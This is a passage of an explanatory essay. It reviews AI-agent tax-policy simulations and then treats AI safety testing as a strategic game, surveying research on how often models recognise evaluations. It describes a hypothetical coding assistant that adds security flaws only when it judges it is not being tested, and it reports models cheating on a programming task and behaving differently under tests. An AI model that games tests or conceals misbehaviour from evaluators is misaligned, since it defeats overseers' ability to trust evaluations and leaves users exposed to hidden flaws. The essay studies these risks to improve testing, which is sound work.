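
In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) built a small simulated economy in which four or ten agents gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses for income. Each agent is a neural network that learns by trial and error to earn more after tax for less work. A planner, also a neural network, sets the tax rate for each income bracket at the start of every simulated year, and the revenue goes back to the agents in equal shares.

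Training the planner and the agents at once is hard, because every change in tax rates changes which behaviour is most rewarding, and every change in behaviour changes which rates are best. Zheng and colleagues therefore staggered the training. At first they kept the penalty for labour low and charged no taxes, so that early losses would not teach the agents to stop working. The agents then faced highly random tax rates and learned to adjust to whatever rates they saw. Then the planner started looking for better rates while the agents continued to learn. This planner judges a tax schedule by the results it gets from agents who have learned to respond to it, whereas the government in Kydland and Prescott's tax credit simulations compared rules as if firms' behaviour were fixed.

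The main benchmark was a formula that the economist Emmanuel Saez published in 2001. It sets the tax rate on an extra dollar of income at

(1 − G) / (1 − G + a × e).

Here G is the value that society places on extra income for people above that income level, relative to extra income for the average person, and a is larger when very high incomes are rarer. The elasticity e is the percentage by which people raise their earnings when they can keep 1% more of each extra dollar. If G is 0 and a is 2, an elasticity of 0.87 gives a tax rate of 36%, and an elasticity of 3 gives 14%.

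In a one-period economy that met the formula's assumptions, the planner and the formula produced practically the same welfare. In the house-building economy, the planner scored higher than the formula on a measure of utility that favours low earners, by 8% with four agents and 2% with ten. It also scored higher on the product of equality and productivity, by 12% with four agents and 8.6% with ten.

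Zheng and colleagues had already set the formula's elasticity to the value that worked best. In the four-agent economy this was about 3, whereas an ordinary regression on the simulated incomes gave 0.87. The regression missed much of the harm from taxes because it ignored how agents affect one another. When the tax on high incomes rose, the best builder bought less wood and stone, so the agents who sold these materials earned less.

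The agents also learned to move income between years. Suppose the tax is 40% on the first 100 earned in a year and 10% on anything above that. An agent that earns 100 in each of two years pays 80, but one that earns 200 in one year and nothing in the next pays 50. The planner's schedule made this possible because it taxed middle incomes more heavily than fairly high ones, but it still produced more welfare than the alternatives.

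Zheng and colleagues wrote that their framework "does not suffer from the Lucas critique", because the agents adapt along with the policy. This is true inside the simulation, as it is of any structural model that economists re-solve under a new rule. To apply the results to a real country, researchers would still have to show that people there have the preferences and choices given to the simulated agents. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the ranking of tax schedules depends on the measure of welfare and on people being unable to respond in ways the model leaves out. Real taxpayers can, for example, emigrate or hide income. Zheng and colleagues warned that their results were not ready for use in real policy.

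### Language models as taxpayers

*LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) replaced these agents with up to 100 copies of a language model, Llama 3.1 8B. Each copy receives a description of a person, such as a 32-year-old founder of a small technology company who sees higher taxes as a punishment for success. The person's earning power comes from a distribution fitted to American census data. The copy repeatedly chooses how many hours to work, and another copy adjusts the tax rates.

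The planner did well only if it gave the workers time to adapt. When it changed taxes every 8 steps, it reached 62% of the best achievable welfare, compared with 90% when it waited 128 steps between changes. The workers needed about 120 steps to settle after a change, so a planner that moves sooner is responding to behaviour that is still changing.

With the seven US tax brackets, the planner's schedule raised simulated welfare by 93% compared with actual US rates. A search that started from the planner's solution raised it by 114%. The planner did worse than Saez's approach in both main comparisons, although the paper's abstract presents it as an improvement.

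The 93% is also hard to interpret. In that version, the language model judges whether each worker would be satisfied with the taxes, and a dissatisfied worker loses utility. Karten and colleagues set the penalty so that a mismatch of one bracket halves a worker's utility. Much of the gain may therefore come from matching taxes to the opinions in the descriptions.

The researchers checked the simulated incomes against census data, but their tests of tax policy compare simulated schedules only with one another and don't check the simulated responses against those of real taxpayers. The responses are likely to differ for several reasons. The simulated workers are sometimes told that working less has lowered their utility and that they should work more. A worker given this advice is mostly optimising a formula the researchers chose, so its response to taxes depends on that formula. It also sees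 its tax rate at every step, whereas most American households didn't notice when the Federal Reserve changed its strategy. And if a language model imitates how people have usually reacted to taxes, it has learned this from texts written under past policies, so it may reproduce a reduced-form relation of the kind Lucas warned against.

Karten and colleagues suggest that letting the workers elect the planner reduces the problem, because the rules then change along with the economy. But elections don't make the workers' responses to a new rule any more realistic. In one run with three workers, two kept electing each other and left the third with about a quarter less utility. This pattern is familiar from politics, so a model trained on text about majority rule could reproduce it even if it couldn't predict how people would react to an unfamiliar tax.

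More recent work has the same gap. *EconAI* (2026) gives its agents memories and personalities that change over time, which may make them more lifelike without making their responses to policy more accurate. *Grounding Large Language Models in DSGE Simulators for Policy Generation and Forecasting* (Dubey, Gupta and Agarwal, 2026) used a language model as the policymaker and judged its decisions by their effects in six simulated economies, since a policy can sound reasonable and still not work. Researchers could test simulated citizens in a similar way, by using them to predict the response to a real tax change made after the model's training data ended, then comparing the prediction with what people did. Until simulated citizens pass such tests, they are better suited to finding loopholes in a policy, such as shifting income between years, than to estimating its effects.

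### Testing as a game

A developer that tests an AI system before release is a controller with a simple policy of releasing the system if it passes. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) describes an example in which a company gives a coding assistant 1,000 test tasks and, if it finds no deliberate security flaws, releases the assistant for 10,000 real tasks. Suppose the assistant behaves as if its payoff were the number of flaws it adds in real use.

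| Assistant's behaviour | Chance of passing | Flaws in use if it passes |
|---|---|---|
| Adds flaws to 1% of tasks, whatever the consequences | 0.004% | 100 |
| Can't tell tests from use, and adds flaws at the rate that pays best | 37% | 10 |
| Can tell tests from use | 100% | 10,000 |

Most people who rely on tests assume the case in the top row, where a bad system almost always fails. In the middle row, the assistant does best by adding a flaw to about one task in a thousand. The company will probably catch it, and even if it doesn't, the risk of failing the test has kept the number of flaws low. In the bottom row, the test provides no information about how the assistant will behave in use.

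The calculation doesn't require an AI system to have desires or to understand anything. Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that detected emissions tests and switched to a cleaner mode, which was enough to make the tests useless.

### How often do models recognise tests?

Researchers usually say that a model recognises a test if its answers, its written reasoning or its internal activity distinguish tests from real use. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues showed nine leading models 1,000 records of interactions from 61 sources and asked whether each record was of a test. They measured accuracy by the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen test a higher score than a randomly chosen real interaction, so guessing would give 0.5. The best model reached 0.83 overall, compared with 0.92 for people who did the same exercise. Models reached up to 0.95 on records of agents carrying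 out tasks.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with 12 models and 746 newer records. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and each company's newest model scored higher than its older ones. Because the records were different, the 0.89 does not show that models are now almost as good as people at this task.

Part of the score reflects writing style. Every model was less likely to judge a conversation to be a test if one of Anthropic's Claude models had written the replies. The score also depends heavily on how the question is worded. GPT-5.4 almost never identified some software and office tasks as tests when Li and colleagues asked about the likely motive behind them, but it nearly always did when asked about their origin.

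These figures show how well models can recognise a test when asked. As *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out, a correct answer afterwards doesn't show that the model had recognised the test while working on it. Developers therefore also count how often a model says, unprompted, that it may be being tested. The table combines figures for Anthropic's models from *where we are on evaluation awareness*, from IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, and from *Overview*, a summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview.

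| Model | Measure | Rate | Earlier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Mentions being tested during behavioural audits | 10–15% | 1–3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Identifies tests correctly | 80% | 72% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Discloses that it may be in a test | 2.3% | 11% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Considers privately whether it is in a test, during audits | about 29% | – |

The UK government's AI Security Institute found that Opus 4.6 identified more tests than its predecessor but mentioned them less often. Rarely mentioning tests is therefore weak evidence that a model hasn't recognised them.

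Rates of test recognition also differ widely between tests. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies* (2026) found that 11 of 15 models treated the interaction as a test in under 5% of cases in every condition. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) also found extremely low rates. But rates seem to be rising. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no sign of recognising tests to nearly the American level within a few months.

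A model that recognizes 80% of tests can still be caught by the rest. Suppose the coding assistant mistakes a fifth of the 1,000 tests for real use and adds a flaw each time. It will add about 200 flaws, and the company will catch it. The danger is greater if some real tasks contain unmistakable signs that no test has, because a system that misbehaves only when it sees those signs will pass any number of these tests. In that case, the company needs more realistic tests.

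### Does recognising a test change what a model does?

A model can recognise a test and still behave as it would in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests, but they would have done better there if they had been behaving well to impress the testers.

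Hsu and Arnesen then told the models that they were being tested, which made no significant difference. Telling a model the test's purpose changed its success rate substantially, and a wrong description had the opposite effect to a correct one. The models that most often stated a wrong purpose in their reasoning also had the largest gaps between tests and use. For example, a model that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence might continue despite a warning. Lucas's firms likewise responded to the policy they believed was in force, whether or not it matched the law.

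In a small experiment in November 2026, described in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a programming task with an opportunity to cheat. It cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark measuring how agents behave. This result fits with Hsu and Arnesen's, although it seems at first to contradict it, because the line reveals both that the task is a test and what it measures. The experiment covers only this one task, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

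*Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* describes a related pattern in an open model, Qwen3-32B. The model complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning treated a request as a test of its ability than as a test of its limits. A single figure for how often a model recognises tests would combine these opposite tendencies.

In other experiments, Anthropic weakened signals inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that were associated with fake or suspicious content. According to *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by FAR.AI, the model then mentioned being tested less often and misbehaved more. This is the best evidence that recognising a test can improve a model's behaviour, though weakening those signals may have changed other things too. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes experiments in which editing open models' written reasoning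 to add or remove remarks about being tested had at most small effects on their answers. A developer therefore can't tell from the recognition rate alone whether test results are too flattering, or by how much, and has to measure the difference in behaviour.

### Where the analogy with economic agents fails

Kovařík and colleagues think evaluators should borrow from the economics of monitoring and of relationships in which one side can't fully observe what the other does, though they expect AI evaluation to differ from these cases in some ways. They cite several opposing views. Some people, such as the AI researcher Andrew Ng, think dealing with strategic behaviour by AI systems can wait until there is more evidence that it is close. Others expect that companies will always be able to make tests indistinguishable from real use, or that examining a model's internal workings will reveal deception.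 A more pessimistic group thinks testing will fail for much more capable systems, so improving it gives a false sense of safety.

The evidence so far supports using game theory to find weaknesses in a test more than to predict what today's models will do. The coding assistant in the example would never do worse in a test it recognised than in real use, but Hsu and Arnesen's models did worse in tests. Kovařík and colleagues argue against waiting, because strategic behaviour might go undetected at first and solutions might take time to develop.

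The largest difference from economics is that a developer can change the agent's goals through training. A government that taxes investment takes firms' desire for profit as given, so an economist can treat that desire as a structural parameter. If a developer trains an AI system on the tests it failed and it then passes, either its goals have changed or it has learned what those tests reward. This is another identification problem, because the test scores would be the same in both cases, and the developer needs evidence from new situations to solve it.

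Copying and resetting AI systems make it easier to compare policies. A central bank sees one economy under one rule at a time, whereas a developer can start identical copies from the same point, give each a different policy and compare the results. The developer can then estimate many policy counterfactuals directly, without a theory of expectations. But a copy in a laboratory is still being tested, however closely the test resembles real use, so this comparison can't show how the system will behave once the testing stops. Partly for this reason, developers also watch systems at work. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring during training and internal use alongside fixed tests.

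Resetting also removes the basis for reputation. In Barro and Gordon's model, a government keeps its promise because people will remember if it doesn't. A system that starts every conversation afresh can't remember whether its developer kept a promise. It can only learn about the developer's past conduct from its training data or from what it reads during a task. It can also learn about published tests from these sources, so each generation of models may know more about how developers test models than the one before, even though no copy remembers being tested.

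Copies of one model also tend to act alike because they share the same learned behaviour. Thousands of copies can do this without coordinating, whereas loan applicants would have to coordinate and find it hard. A thousand tests of one model therefore provide much less evidence about AI systems in general than a thousand loan applications provide about borrowers.

AI systems also change far faster than people do. Economists hope that tastes stay roughly constant for decades, but a developer may replace a model within months. In peralice's experiment, the line about the benchmark reduced cheating by Claude Fable 5.1 from 57% to 53%. A developer that relied on that result would have expected cheating by Fable 5.2 to fall by about 4 points, but it fell by 27.
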